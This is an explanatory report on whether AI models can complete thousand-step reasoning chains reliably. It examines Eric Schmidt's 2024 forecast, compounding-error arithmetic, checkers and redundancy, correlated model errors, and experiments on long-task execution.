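# Reliable thousand-step reasoning by AI models: the forecast, the evidence and what it would require

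## The forecast of thousand-step recipes and what it claims

In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, who led Google from 2001 to 2011, forecast that within five years artificial intelligence would produce "1,000-step recipes" for important problems in medicine, materials science and climate change. The forecast depends on whether AI models can get a long series of steps right when each step builds on the ones before it. Researchers study that ability with puzzles, programming tasks, mathematical proofs and laboratory work. The main doubt is that errors accumulate over a long chain, so a model that rarely makes a mistake on any one step may still almost never complete a thousand steps correctly. Schmidt's deadline falls in May 2029, and slightly more than half the time had passed by December 2026.

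### What Schmidt said, and when

Eric Schmidt made the forecast in an interview with Nathan Gardels, Noema's *Mapping AI's Rapid Advance*. The magazine's contributor page, Noema's *Eric Schmidt*, dates it to May 21, 2024. Schmidt started from the context window, which is the text a model can take into account at one time. With a long enough window, he argued, a user can take the model's answer, feed it back in and ask another question. In his example, a user asks for the first step in a recipe for a drug, and the model lists materials to buy. The user reports having bought them and asks what comes next. The next answer is to buy a mixing pan, and the user then asks how long to mix. Schmidt called this chain-of-thought reasoning, then forecast that within five years "we should be able to produce 1,000-step recipes" that solve major problems. He did not say how big a step is or why he chose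 1,000, which was probably just a round figure for "very many".

He tied the forecast to two other developments, agents and "text to action". He described agents as language models that can learn something new. An agent, he said, might read all of chemistry, form hypotheses, test them in a lab and add the results to what it knows. With "text to action", a user describes a piece of software and the model writes it. He also said the context window was on its way to being infinitely long.

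In the Noema interview, Schmidt mentioned lab tests as part of his point about agents. He did not say that anyone would test the steps of a recipe, or even the finished recipe. He had said something closer to that a month earlier, in a lecture at Stanford. A news report reposted by Moomoo places the lecture in April 2024 and its release on YouTube in August. *Ex-Google CEO Schmidt advised students to steal TikTok’s IP* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reported that the video was soon removed at Schmidt's request, but transcripts survive. In uithub's *The Age of AI*, a rough transcript of the whole event, a student asks how people will get AI systems to do what they want. Schmidt answers that one has to assume "tests for efficacy", some way of knowing that the system succeeded. He then says people believe that models will generate a thousand steps of chain-of-thought reasoning "in the next few years".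 He compares this to building recipes, and says you can run one and "actually test that it produced the correct outcome".

So the original idea included testing, but only a single test at the end. If that test fails, whoever runs it has to guess which step went wrong.

Schmidt's later remarks focus on chains of agents. In November 2024 he told the podcast host Lynn Thoman that agents can pass their results to one another in English until the chain can design a building or a ship (transcript in Thoman (2024), *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt on AI*). In the same conversation he called current systems "fantastic advisors" and warned against putting them anywhere near human life or critical infrastructure. At a summit in Paris in July 2025 he gave the example of building a house, in which one agent finds the lot, another works out the rules, others design the building and select the contractor,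 and in America a last one sues the contractor. Sadki (2025), in *Eric Schmidt’s San Francisco Consensus about the impact of artificial intelligence*, quotes him saying that this workflow is true of every business and every government. It has about five steps, each of which stands for weeks or months of human work, far more than a step like "buy a mixing pan".

Schmidt came closest to describing testing along the way in March 2026 (The Singju Post, 2026). He described a programmer at a startup who writes a specification of what he wants, then an evaluation function (a program that scores the result), and starts the system at seven in the evening. It finishes at about four in the morning, while he is asleep. Schmidt's condition was that you can define the evaluation function. The function can run many times in one night, so the system can detect errors during the run. But it scores the product,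 so it may miss some of the bad steps along the way.

Schmidt's time frame hardly changed. In July 2025 he predicted "specialized savants in every field within five years", according to The Singju Post's *What Artificial Superintelligence Will Actually Look Like* (2025), and that December The Harvard Crimson (2025) quoted him saying that programs able to generate medical conjectures and discover new facts looked "very close". His description of the work did change, from a long list of instructions to chains of agents and then to loops that run against an automatic test. The 2026 example is also about software, where such a test takes almost no resources to run, whereas the 2024 forecast was about drugs and materials.

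### The terms

A language model is a program that calculates which token, a short word or piece of a word, is likely to come next in a text. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Developers also measure the context window in tokens. At Stanford, Schmidt talked about windows of a million tokens, but he said that a model with 20 books in its window "forgets the middle". In a long recipe, step 900 may depend on a quantity from step 400, and the model may fail to use that quantity even when it is in the window.

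A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Schmidt used the phrase more loosely, for a back-and-forth between a person and a model. Another transcript of the lecture, Scraps from the Loft's *The Impact of AI Advancements*, comes from a video whose host interjected that he understood the term slightly differently. At first, users got chains of thought by asking for them. In notes on the work of the AI researcher Denny Zhou, Buteau credits Kojima and colleagues with finding that adding "Let's think step by step" to a question improved results on several reasoning benchmarks. The notes also describe least-to-most prompting, in which the model splits a problem into easier subquestions and then solves them in order.

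A language model can do longer calculations if it writes down the intermediate steps. It calculates each token in one pass through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer can build only on the layers below it. A model with 100 layers therefore has room for roughly 100 rounds of dependent calculation per token, however hard the question. Suppose someone gives it a starting number and 1,000 instructions to apply in order, and wants only the final number back. Some chains have shortcuts, but without one the work does not fit into one pass. If the model writes down every intermediate number, each pass only has to apply one instruction to the latest number and write the result. The text acts as a memory, and the amount of serial work can grow with the length of the text. However, if the model writes a wrong number, the next pass starts from that number.

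A reasoning model is one whose developers have trained it to write a long chain of thought before answering, without being asked to by the user. OpenAI's o1, from autumn 2024, was the first that many people saw. An agent is a model that acts, sees the result and acts again, in a loop. Its actions might be searches, computer commands or orders to a laboratory robot. In *AI shifts toward 'slow thinking' as agent era approaches* (Lee, 2026), Ed Chi, a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, describes language models, reasoning models and agents as successive stages. In practice, the last two overlap. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, says in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that o1-preview could not use tools, but its successor o3 could use them during its chain of thought. OpenAI had wanted this from the start, and it took about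 six months to build.

In this report, a step is one unit of work whose result later steps use. People apply the word to a token, a move in a puzzle, a line of a proof and a week in a laboratory. If a step is a token, Schmidt's forecast came true within months, since reasoning models routinely write thousands of tokens. A thousand laboratory procedures, however, could take a team years. A checker is whatever judges a step right or wrong, whether a program, a second model, a person or an experiment.

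### Three readings of the forecast

The forecast could mean that a model writes a thousand-step plan but does not carry it out (the plan reading), or that a model carries out a thousand steps by itself (the solo reading). It could also mean that a model, tools and people complete a thousand steps together, with checks between them (the joint reading).

Schmidt's wording favours the plan reading, in which models "produce" recipes or "generate" steps and somebody else runs them. But he also promised solutions to important problems, and a plan doesn't solve a problem until someone carries it out. His drug example, in which a person does the buying and mixing and reports back, partly fits the joint reading but lacks the checks. He gave a fuller example of the joint reading at Stanford, where he described a nonprofit, with money from a foundation of his, that uses a system called ChemCrow to generate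 hypotheses about proteins. A lab tests them overnight, and the system learns from the results. His talk of millions of agents working everywhere seems closer to the solo reading.

A model that can write a good plan may still fail to carry it out alone. For example, it could write a faultless ciabatta recipe but ruin the bread when it has to control a robot kitchen, because at step nine it loses track of whether it has added the salt and adds it again.

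Now suppose the oven runs 30 degrees cool. The written recipe says 25 minutes, so anyone who follows it exactly gets an underbaked loaf. A model doing the baking itself, with a thermometer in the bread, leaves the loaf in for another ten minutes and gets a decent result. The solo run therefore succeeds even though the written recipe would have failed.

A person following a model's recipe can catch mistakes that the model would also make if it baked the bread itself. Suppose the model writes two tablespoons of salt instead of two teaspoons. A cook who tastes the dough notices and starts again, wasting some flour. But a person can also introduce mistakes. A cook who has never made ciabatta sees the wet dough, decides that the recipe must be wrong and kneads in another cup of flour. The loaf comes out dense, though the model would have got it right working alone.

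Evidence for one of these readings is therefore weak evidence for the others. A model that can execute a long list of instructions may be unable to write one, and when a model succeeds with a perfect checker, much of that success is due to the checker.

### What the recipe comparison leaves out

A recipe resembles long reasoning in several ways. The order of the steps matters, since dough has to rise before it goes into the oven. Later steps depend on earlier ones, so a mistake in weighing the flour still affects the result at the end. A recipe also has natural places to stop, taste and correct, and most of the hope for long chains of reasoning rests on similar chances to check and fix mistakes.

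The recipe comparison leaves out the testing that a cookbook author does, often several times, before printing a recipe. The reader follows a plan that is known to work, so if the bread fails, the reader can fairly blame the execution. A thousand-step recipe for a new drug has not been tested this way. If the drug does nothing, the recipe may have been wrong or someone may have made a mistake at step 612, and the failure alone does not show which. Checking the work partway through is also harder. An experienced baker knows how ciabatta dough should feel after an hour, but nobody knows what the intermediate product of an untried synthesis should look like, except from theory or from the same model that proposed the synthesis.

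Results also take longer to check in some fields than in others. A cook can taste a dish in a few seconds, but the last check on a drug is a trial in patients. In his 2025 TED talk, transcribed in Coconote's *Eric Schmidt's Insights on AI Development*, Schmidt said that stage-3 trials ultimately drive the cost of drugs, and mentioned a startup that had "allegedly" found a way to make them ten times cheaper. In the July 2025 interview in The Singju Post, he said he expected programming and mathematics to advance first because a system can practise them repeatedly using only electricity, without sensors or data from the real world. Medicine, materials and climate, the fields he named in 2024, mostly lack that advantage. His answer was that mathematics and programming speed up all the other sciences. They may well do so, but a drug recipe that a model writes in an afternoon would still have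 to be tested in patients.

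## The arithmetic of compounding error

Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, whatever happened on the other steps, and nobody corrects its mistakes. The chance that it gets all n steps right is p^n. At 99% per step, it has a 90% chance of completing ten steps without a mistake, a 37% chance of completing a hundred, and about one chance in 23,000 of completing a thousand.

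The same rule gives the number of steps n that a model can complete at a chosen success rate s. Setting p^n equal to s and taking logarithms gives n = ln(s)/ln(p), which *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calls the horizon length.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of 1,000 steps without an error | Horizon length at 50% success | Horizon length at 90% success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
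| 99% | 0.004% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 37% | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 90% | 6,931 | 1,054 |
| 99.999% | 99% | 69,314 | 10,536 |

To complete 1,000 steps half the time, a model must average no more than one error in about 1,440 steps. For 90% success the limit is one in about 9,500, and for 99% it is one in about 99,500. A model that completes 1,000 steps half the time can complete only about 14 steps with 99% reliability.

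The size of a step matters just as much. If each of a thousand laboratory procedures contains a hundred small actions that all have to be right, the chain is 100,000 actions long, and completing it 90% of the time requires an error rate of no more than about one in 950,000 actions.

When p is close to 1, the horizon at 50% success is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Sinha and colleagues point out that small gains on a single-step test can therefore lengthen the horizon a lot. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to the test score, but it lengthens the horizon from 69 steps to 693. Getting from 69 steps to 1,000 takes about four halvings of the error rate.

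### LeCun's argument against language models

In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this rule to argue that autoregressive language models, which build on their own output, have no future in their present form. In his version each step is a token, and e is the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n. He accepted that training can reduce e, but not that it can eliminate it. The slides for his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (2024) show a small tree of correct answers inside a larger tree of all possible token sequences. He concluded that such models "are doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

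Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions the assumptions that errors are equally likely everywhere, independent and impossible to recover from. With a small enough e, the formula fits any single success rate, so testing the argument requires measuring how success falls as answers get longer.

Tokens are not all equally likely to be wrong. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) replies to LeCun that only 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, and that the rest become highly predictable as the text grows. It replaces his formula with (1 − a)^k × (1 − b)^(n − k), where a is the error rate on the k key tokens and b is the much lower rate on the others.

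Unequal error rates do not by themselves make a long text more likely to be right, though. Suppose a model writes 10,000 tokens, getting each of 100 key tokens wrong 0.1% of the time and each of the others wrong one time in ten million. The whole text is right 90% of the time. The average error rate is about one in 100,000, and putting that average into LeCun's formula also gives 90%.

The reply therefore depends on k growing more slowly than n. If k grows only with the logarithm of n, success falls as a power of n, which is much slower than exponential decay. If k stops growing, success more or less stops falling. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize this slower growth but have not fitted it to data. They also describe the share of key tokens as "small and stable", which seems to conflict with the hypothesis, because with a stable share k grows in proportion to n and success still decays exponentially,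 just at a lower rate.

This reply fits a thousand-step recipe poorly, because most of the steps are needed for a later one. *The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, re-examined the experiments cited for steep decay. It found that success fell mainly with the number of facts involved or the size of the problem, not with the number of tokens as such. But it comes close to conceding the point about recipes when it says that reliability "remains hard" where the number of hard decisions grows with the length of the task. More practically, it found that errors repeat. On one set of short programming problems, two types of error made up 86% of the failures of 14 models. A developer can then remove a whole type of error with one tool, such as a Python interpreter for arithmetic. That lowers e and so raises the success rate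 the formula gives.

*Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. The rule does not strictly need it, because the chance of a perfect run is always the product of the chances of getting each step right, given that all the earlier ones were right. The rule goes wrong only when the chance of getting the next step right changes along the way, for example because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose that a model makes one error in 100,000 steps on nine tasks out of ten, and one in 100 on the tenth. Its average error rate is about 0.1%, so the rule predicts that it completes 1,000 steps without error 36% of the time, but it actually does so 89% of the time. Over 10,000 steps, the rule predicts 0.004%, but the actual rate is 81%. On the hard tasks, the model still has almost no chance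 of a perfect run at either length.

The rule can work well on a uniform task. In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra take a number through 16 steps, each time multiplying it by a constant, adding another constant and keeping the last 16 digits. They had already measured an error rate of 4.9% per step, and from that they forecast that the model would get 45% of the chains right. It got 51 out of 100 right. The error rate still varied sharply between points in a chain, so a good forecast of the total does not show that the steps were equally hard.

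LeCun's tree already allows for different but equally good words, which answers another objection from critics, that there is more than one correct way to answer. It is less clear when an answer leaves the tree. If a model writes a wrong line, then notices and corrects it, the final answer can still be right, so by LeCun's definition the wrong line never left the tree. In that case e covers only the errors that nothing later repairs, and nobody can calculate it by counting mistakes. In the discussion of *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs are doomed* on the forum LessWrong, one reader made the related objection that text need not be false or incoherent just because it departs from what a model saw in training.

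Recovery is probably the weakest point in the argument. Miranda instead models a run that can go off track and come back. If each step takes an on-track run off track with probability e and brings an off-track run back with probability r, then over many steps the run is on track a share r/(e + r) of the time. With e at 1% and r at 10%, that share is about 91%, and it stays there however long the run gets. But coming back on track has to mean that the mistake is gone, and whether that is possible depends on the work. A programmer can restore yesterday's version of a file, but a chemist who has poured the wrong reagent into the only batch cannot take it out.

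### Checking and retrying

A checker makes recovery systematic. Suppose the model attempts a step, the checker judges the result, and the model tries again whenever the checker rejects it. The model is wrong with probability e, and the checker misses a share m of the wrong results. For now, assume that it never rejects a right one. An attempt can end in three ways:

- The result is right and the checker accepts it, with probability 1 − e.
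- The result is wrong and the checker accepts it, with probability em.
- The result is wrong and the checker rejects it, with probability e(1 − m), and the model tries again.

Only accepted results enter the chain, so an accepted step is wrong with probability em/(1 − e + em).

If the model makes an error on 1% of steps, a checker that misses 5% of errors raises the chance of completing 1,000 steps from 0.004% to 60%. A checker that misses 1% raises it to 90%. Retries add only about 10 attempts to the 1,000 steps. The checker multiplies the error rate by roughly the fraction of errors it misses, so catching 95% of errors helps about as much as cutting the model's own error rate by a factor of 20.

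Real checkers also raise false alarms. If the checker rejects a share f of correct results, an accepted step is wrong with probability em/((1 − e)(1 − f) + em), and the model needs an average of 1/((1 − e)(1 − f) + em) attempts per step. Zhao and colleagues prove a more general version that covers several checks per attempt. With e at 1% and m at 5%, a false-alarm rate of 20% raises the number of attempts for 1,000 steps to about 1,260, and a rate of 50% raises it to about 2,020. False alarms also reduce accuracy, because each extra attempt is another chance to make a mistake that the checker misses. A 20% rate lowers the chance of completing the chain correctly from 60% to 53%, and a 50% rate lowers it to 36%.

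The formula assumes that each attempt at a step is independent of the last. Suppose the model gets 99% of steps right every time and the other 1% wrong every time, because it does not know how to do them. The average error rate is still 1%. The checker misses one error in 20, so on average it accepts a wrong result for each of these steps after about 20 attempts. With unlimited retries, the chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly is back at 0.004%. Limiting retries would not complete the chain either, but it would show where the model got stuck.

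How often to test a chain depends on how much work each test takes. With a single perfect test at the end, as in Schmidt's Stanford lecture, a model that makes an error on 1% of steps needs about 23,000 full runs, or 23 million steps, to produce one 1,000-step chain that passes. The alternative is to test at intervals and go back to the last good checkpoint after a failure. Zhao and colleagues show that when tests take fairly little work, the best interval is roughly the square root of c/e, where c is the work per test, measured in steps, and e is the error rate per step. If a test takes as much work as one step, the best interval is ten steps, and the whole chain takes about as much work as 1,220 steps.

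They also tried this on the 16-step number task. A program tested GPT-6 Astra's work every four steps, and 99 of 100 chains came out right, using the equivalent of about 25 model calls instead of 16. A program can test arithmetic, but other tests, such as a trial in patients, are slow and expensive. In those cases it is better to test less often, although more work is then lost each time a test fails.

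### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Engineers had the same problem with early computers, whose vacuum tubes often failed. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1952) asked whether a machine could be reliable if its parts sometimes failed. The lectures, published in 1956, start from a memory cell that stores a yes or a no and has a small probability of flipping it by mistake on every cycle. If that probability is 0.1%, the cell is right only 57% of the time after 1,000 cycles, and its accuracy falls toward 50% as the cycles continue.

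Von Neumann's remedy was redundancy. Three copies of a machine do the same calculation, and a part he called a majority organ passes on the result that at least two of them give. If each copy is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, at least two are wrong about 0.03% of the time. But the majority organ can also fail. Shannon (1958), in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, compared this to the old question of who will watch the watchman, since each vote would need another vote to check it.

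Von Neumann showed that this works if the parts are good enough. Repeated voting can hold the error rate steady at a little above the majority organ's own failure rate, provided the organ fails less than one time in six. Above that limit, errors build up until the output is meaningless. *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (2007) credits Evans and Schulman with a formula for the exact limit in one class of networks, which gives the same one in six for parts with three inputs. To make an arbitrary network reliable, von Neumann's construction needed a failure rate below 0.73% and roughly tripled the number of parts for each extra step in the longest chain. He estimated that at 160 steps the machine would need more parts than there are electrons in the universe.

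Von Neumann therefore designed a second scheme, in which a bundle of wires replaces each single wire. If at least 93% of the wires in a bundle carry a signal, it counts as a yes, and if at most 7% do, it counts as a no. After every operation, a restoring stage pushes that share back towards 100% or 0%. If the parts fail less than 1.07% of the time, the scheme can make the final error arbitrarily small. With parts that fail 0.5% of the time, a bundle of 1,000 wires malfunctions on 2.7% of operations, and a bundle of 10,000 on fewer than two in ten billion. He thought that a useful machine would need bundles of about 20,000 wires, which was impractical at the time. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) calls the alternation of computing and correcting the hallmark of his construction.

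A model that has each step checked before moving on follows the same pattern. It can even have an advantage over von Neumann's machine, because its checker may be an ordinary computer program that practically never fails and so doesn't need checking itself.

But his result also requires the parts to fail largely independently. Wires that branch from the same source carry the same errors, so he shuffled the wires between stages. Without the shuffling, he warned, it could happen that "the machine remembers its mistakes". He also called it unrealistic to assume that a part always fails at the same rate.

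### When the copies make the same mistake

Language models' errors are correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged the same set of about 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on 51 of them. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. The panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports a similar problem across 67 models. Choosing among the models' answers cannot help on a question they all get wrong, so the share of such questions limits how accurate any such combination can be. That share was well above what the correlations between pairs of models would suggest.

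Adding copies can even do harm. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) analyses a majority vote among three agents. On the harder tasks, the strongest agent rarely failed, and the paper attributes most of the system's failures to the two weaker agents failing together and outvoting the strongest one.

Repeated checks have the same weakness. The checker described earlier, which misses 5% of errors, gives a 60% chance of completing 1,000 steps. If a second checker also misses 5%, but independently, the two together miss 0.25% and the chance rises to about 97.5%. If the second checker misses exactly the same errors as the first, the chance stays at 60%, however many more such checkers are added. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out the cases in between. In one example, half of the candidate answers are right at the start and each check misses 30%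 of errors on average, with a moderate correlation between checks. After ten checks, 1.8% of the answers that passed are wrong, compared with about six in a million if the checks were independent.

Han also cites a finding that 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of the errors in their own answers, though they caught the same errors when someone else presented them. With a 1% error rate per step, a checker that misses that share of errors leaves a 0.15% chance of completing 1,000 steps. Han advises using a different kind of checker, such as a model from another family, a tool or a different source of evidence, instead of adding more of the same kind.

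Redundancy does not protect against a wrong plan. Suppose a task gives a drug dose per kilogram of body weight, and the model reads it as the dose per patient. Ten copies of the model will probably read it the same way, and a checker that compares each calculation with the plan will find no error. If there is a 10% chance of such a misreading at the start, the chance of success cannot exceed 90%, however short the chain or reliable the checker. To catch the mistake, someone has to compare the plan with something outside it, such as the original prescription or the result of an experiment.

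## Controlled experiments on carrying out a given plan

A model that fails at a long task may have chosen the wrong steps, lacked a fact it needed or made a mistake while carrying out a good plan, and the final answer rarely shows which. Some researchers therefore give the model the whole plan and all the knowledge it needs, so that any failure comes from carrying out the plan.

Sinha and colleagues split each step of execution into looking up a fact and combining it with earlier results. An agent booking a flight, for example, looks up the baggage rules and combines them with what it has found so far. Their September 2025 experiment includes only these two operations.

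### The running-sum task

The model gets a list of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. Every turn it receives one word, looks up the number, adds it to a running total and replies with the new total. If "apple" is 5, "grape" is −4 and "mango" is −1, and the words arrive in that order, the correct replies are 5, 1 and 0. The sequence of words it receives is the plan, the list is the knowledge, and a step is one lookup and one addition.

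Sinha and colleagues scored the replies in two ways. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake so far. Turn accuracy is the share of runs in which the latest update is right, even if the previous total was wrong. If a model wrongly replies 2 after "grape" and then 1 after "mango", the run has failed, but the third turn still counts as correct, because 2 minus 1 is 1.

The first tests used open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, answering without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step, yet the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to cause that drop, far higher than the model's error rate on its first turn. Turn accuracy fell as the runs went on, so the models were not just carrying old mistakes forward.

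The models stayed almost perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. When they were given the numbers and had to keep a running total, their accuracy fell slowly. It fell much faster when they also had to look up the numbers.

Larger models lasted for more turns, although the task needed no knowledge that the smaller ones lacked. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a larger model may contain redundant internal circuits whose errors partly cancel out. They tried to imitate this from outside by taking several answers from Gemma3 12B at every turn and keeping the most common one, using about as many tokens as written reasoning would have taken. This majority vote helped only slightly. It did not match a larger model, let alone the same model with written reasoning. Correlated errors would explain that. (Voting on small steps that each go to the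 model as a separate task is a different design, which a later section covers.)

### Self-conditioning

Turn accuracy could fall because the context gets longer or because the context contains more of the model's own mistakes. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with ones they had written, in which they controlled the share of wrong answers. They measured turn accuracy at turn 100.

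Even with a fully correct history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Accuracy fell further when the history contained more planted errors. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model makes more errors when its context contains its own earlier errors. They attribute this to training, which teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another.

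Increasing model size helped with long histories but not with errors in those histories. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but got worse as the share of planted errors rose.

With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models kept about the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that their developers trained them with rewards for correct results, which may weaken their tendency to continue the text in the most likely way. Another is that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasons from scratch each time. Writing out reasoning was not enough by itself to prevent earlier errors from causing new ones, because Gemma3 models that did so on request still made more errors when the history contained errors.

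Two simpler remedies had mixed success. Keeping only the last few turns in the context let models continue for longer, but only because the latest total sums up everything before it. In a recipe, dropping earlier turns could delete a quantity that a much later step needs. Sinha and colleagues also told the models to recheck the old total before each update. This helped Gemma3 in early turns but used up its context window sooner, and the Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

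### Thousands of steps in one answer

In a second experiment, the model received all the words at once and had to give only the final sum. Sinha and colleagues searched for the longest list that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not handle more than six words at that accuracy. Reasoning models did far better. The last two columns below show what the rule of constant error rates from the previous section would imply.

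| Model | Longest list at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate | Implied chance of 1,000 steps without error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 words | 1 in 9,800 | 90% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 words | 1 in 1,900 | 60% |
| Grok 4 | 384 words | 1 in 1,700 | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 words | 1 in 540 | 16% |

By this measure, a model could already complete more than a thousand steps in 2025, if a step is one lookup and one addition. The lengths are approximate, since Sinha and colleagues ran only 20 to 50 lists per frontier model. The last column probably overstates the performance of the bottom three models, because it extends their results to lists much longer than they could handle, and success tends to fall faster than the rule predicts.

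A more basic problem is that the 2,176 steps need not form a chain. The order of the words does not affect the sum, so a model could add up parts of the list separately, or count how often each of the 100 words occurs and multiply each count by that word's value. Sinha and colleagues point out that a model can in theory compute such a sum in parallel, within a fixed number of layers, and that future models might learn to do so. The turn-by-turn version avoids this problem because each word arrives only after the model has answered the previous one.

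They therefore added a version in which each word stands for a 2×2 matrix, a table of four numbers, and the model must multiply the matrices in order. Mathematicians generally believe that no fixed number of layers is enough for arbitrarily long products of this kind. Without written reasoning, the models could not multiply even two matrices. With it, they could multiply many more, so the benefit of writing out the steps does not depend on the shortcut.

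### Does a longer task make the same step harder?

The running-sum results suggest that errors become more frequent as a run goes on. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) asked whether a step also becomes harder merely because it belongs to a longer task. An assumption behind statistics on agents' success, discussed in a later section, motivated the study. It is separate from the work by Zhao, Guo and colleagues on 16-step chains in the previous section.

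The model gets a starting digit and two lists of numbers. At each step it multiplies the current value by the next number in the first list and adds the next number in the second. If the value is 3 and the next numbers are 2 and −1, the new value is 5. Zhao chose the numbers to keep every value between 0 and 9, so the arithmetic never gets harder. The 24-step version of each problem is the first 24 steps of its 48-step version.

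In the pilot, Qwen3-8B attempted 100 problems eight times at each length, with reasoning switched on. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. Three more experiments, each with new problems, showed the same effect.

| Experiment | Model | Steps in the short and long versions | Fall in the share of runs with all shared steps right |
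| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 points |
| Replication, same sampling settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 14.0 points |
| Replication, recommended settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 12.8 points |
| Breakdown of the causes | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 9.5 points |
| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 points |

Zhao preregistered the design and main analyses of all four experiments. Zhao did not use an outside registry, so Zhao's own dated records are the only evidence that the plans came before the data. But the effect is large, and it appeared in two models from different developers.

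Under the recommended settings, the extra errors came late. The 24-step and 48-step versions did equally well after six steps and differed by only two points after 18. Among runs still correct after step 18, the failure rate over steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% in the 24-step version and 13.4% in the 48-step version.

A 48-step task has longer lists than a 24-step task and asks for more steps. To separate the two effects, Zhao gave the model lists of 48 numbers but asked for only the first 24 values. On Qwen3-8B, the longer lists lowered success by 11.5 points, while asking for more steps lowered it by 1.3, too little to distinguish from zero. On gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists lowered success by 16.9 points and asking for more steps lowered it by 11.4, although part of the 11.4-point drop comes from runs that ended without a readable answer. The longer lists added 144 tokens to Qwen3-8B's prompt,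 a tiny fraction of its context window.

Losing its place in the list probably explains some of the model's errors but not all. Of the 100 first errors that Qwen3-8B made on steps 19 to 24 of the long task, 74 matched the value it would have got by using a number one or two places away. However, with such small numbers, many wrong values match a wrong entry by chance. In a larger set of 1,066 errors, 727 matched a nearby entry, but 402 matched one five or six places away. The longer lists also led the model to write about 40% more text, and Zhao could not separate the effect of the extra text from that of the lookup.

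Zhao then gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new 24-step task, starting from the correct value at step 24. Its failure rate fell to between 1.4% and 4.6% per six steps, about the same as in an ordinary short task. In the unbroken pilot runs, the share that got all 48 steps right was 49.5 percentage points lower than it would have been if the second half of each problem had been as easy as the first.

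This strengthens the case for checkpoints beyond the arithmetic alone. The calculation in the previous section assumed that each step is equally hard, however long the stretch between checks. If shorter stretches also make each step easier, checkpoints save work by preventing some errors as well as catching others early. But Zhao supplied the correct midpoint. In a real task somebody has to verify it, because 24 correct steps would not fix a wrong starting value. The restart also removed the model's earlier reasoning from the context, so the shorter lists may not explain all of the improvement.

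### Why longer tasks produce more errors per step

The same pattern appears in stronger models. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three others, without tools, on repetitive tasks such as replacing each letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet, or adding two long numbers. For all 19 combinations of model and task variant, success fell faster with length than it would with a constant error rate. It dropped to 50% at lengths between 7 and 344 letters, digits or symbols.

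A mixture of easy and hard problems cannot explain this, because it has the opposite effect, so the error rate per step has to be higher in longer tasks. The design may exaggerate how early the drop comes, because Hou and colleagues put ten problems into each prompt and the model was writing ten long answers in one reply.

Hou and colleagues also tried splitting up a task in which the model multiplies two strings of symbols from quantum mechanics. Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate fell to 50% at a length of about 80 when it did the whole string at once, at 136 when the work was split into two pieces, and at 155 when it was split into three. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash handled the pieces but often made mistakes when combining them, which cancelled much of the gain. The researchers describe the decline with a model from physics in which errors at different positions influence one another, but they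 leave the mechanism open.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a mechanism for the errors language models make on repetitive tasks. A model calculates each token using attention, which weighs the earlier tokens by relevance and draws information from them. On a repetitive task it should attend to only a few tokens, such as two digits and a carry, but Raju and Netrapalli suggest that it also gives the irrelevant ones a little weight. These small errors add up over the context, and the model writes a wrong token when their total crosses a threshold.

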